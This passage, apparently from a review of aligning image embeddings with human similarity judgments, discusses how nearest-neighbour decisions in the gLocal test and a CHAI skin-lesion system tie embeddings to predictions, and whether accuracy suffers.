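The connection is much stronger when a system bases its decision on the neighbours. In the gLocal test for images from outside a class, the system used the distance to the five nearest neighbours to decide, so the transformed embedding determined both the neighbours and the answer. The CHAI skin-lesion system, which used a hierarchical triplet rule, also based its decisions on the neighbours, while the model trained with Liu and colleagues' joint loss used a separate final layer for prediction.

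When neighbours vote on a label, changing the neighbours can change the prediction, so a real trade-off would lower accuracy. Neither of the two tests that used neighbour votes or distances found a clear loss. The gLocal test used everyday photographs and textures, where people's categories largely match the labels. The CHAI groups never mixed diagnoses, so they could not pull a melanoma towards a harmless lookalike. A harder test would use people's free similarity judgments of images like the chest X-rays, where the image that looks most similar can be the worst match for the disease.
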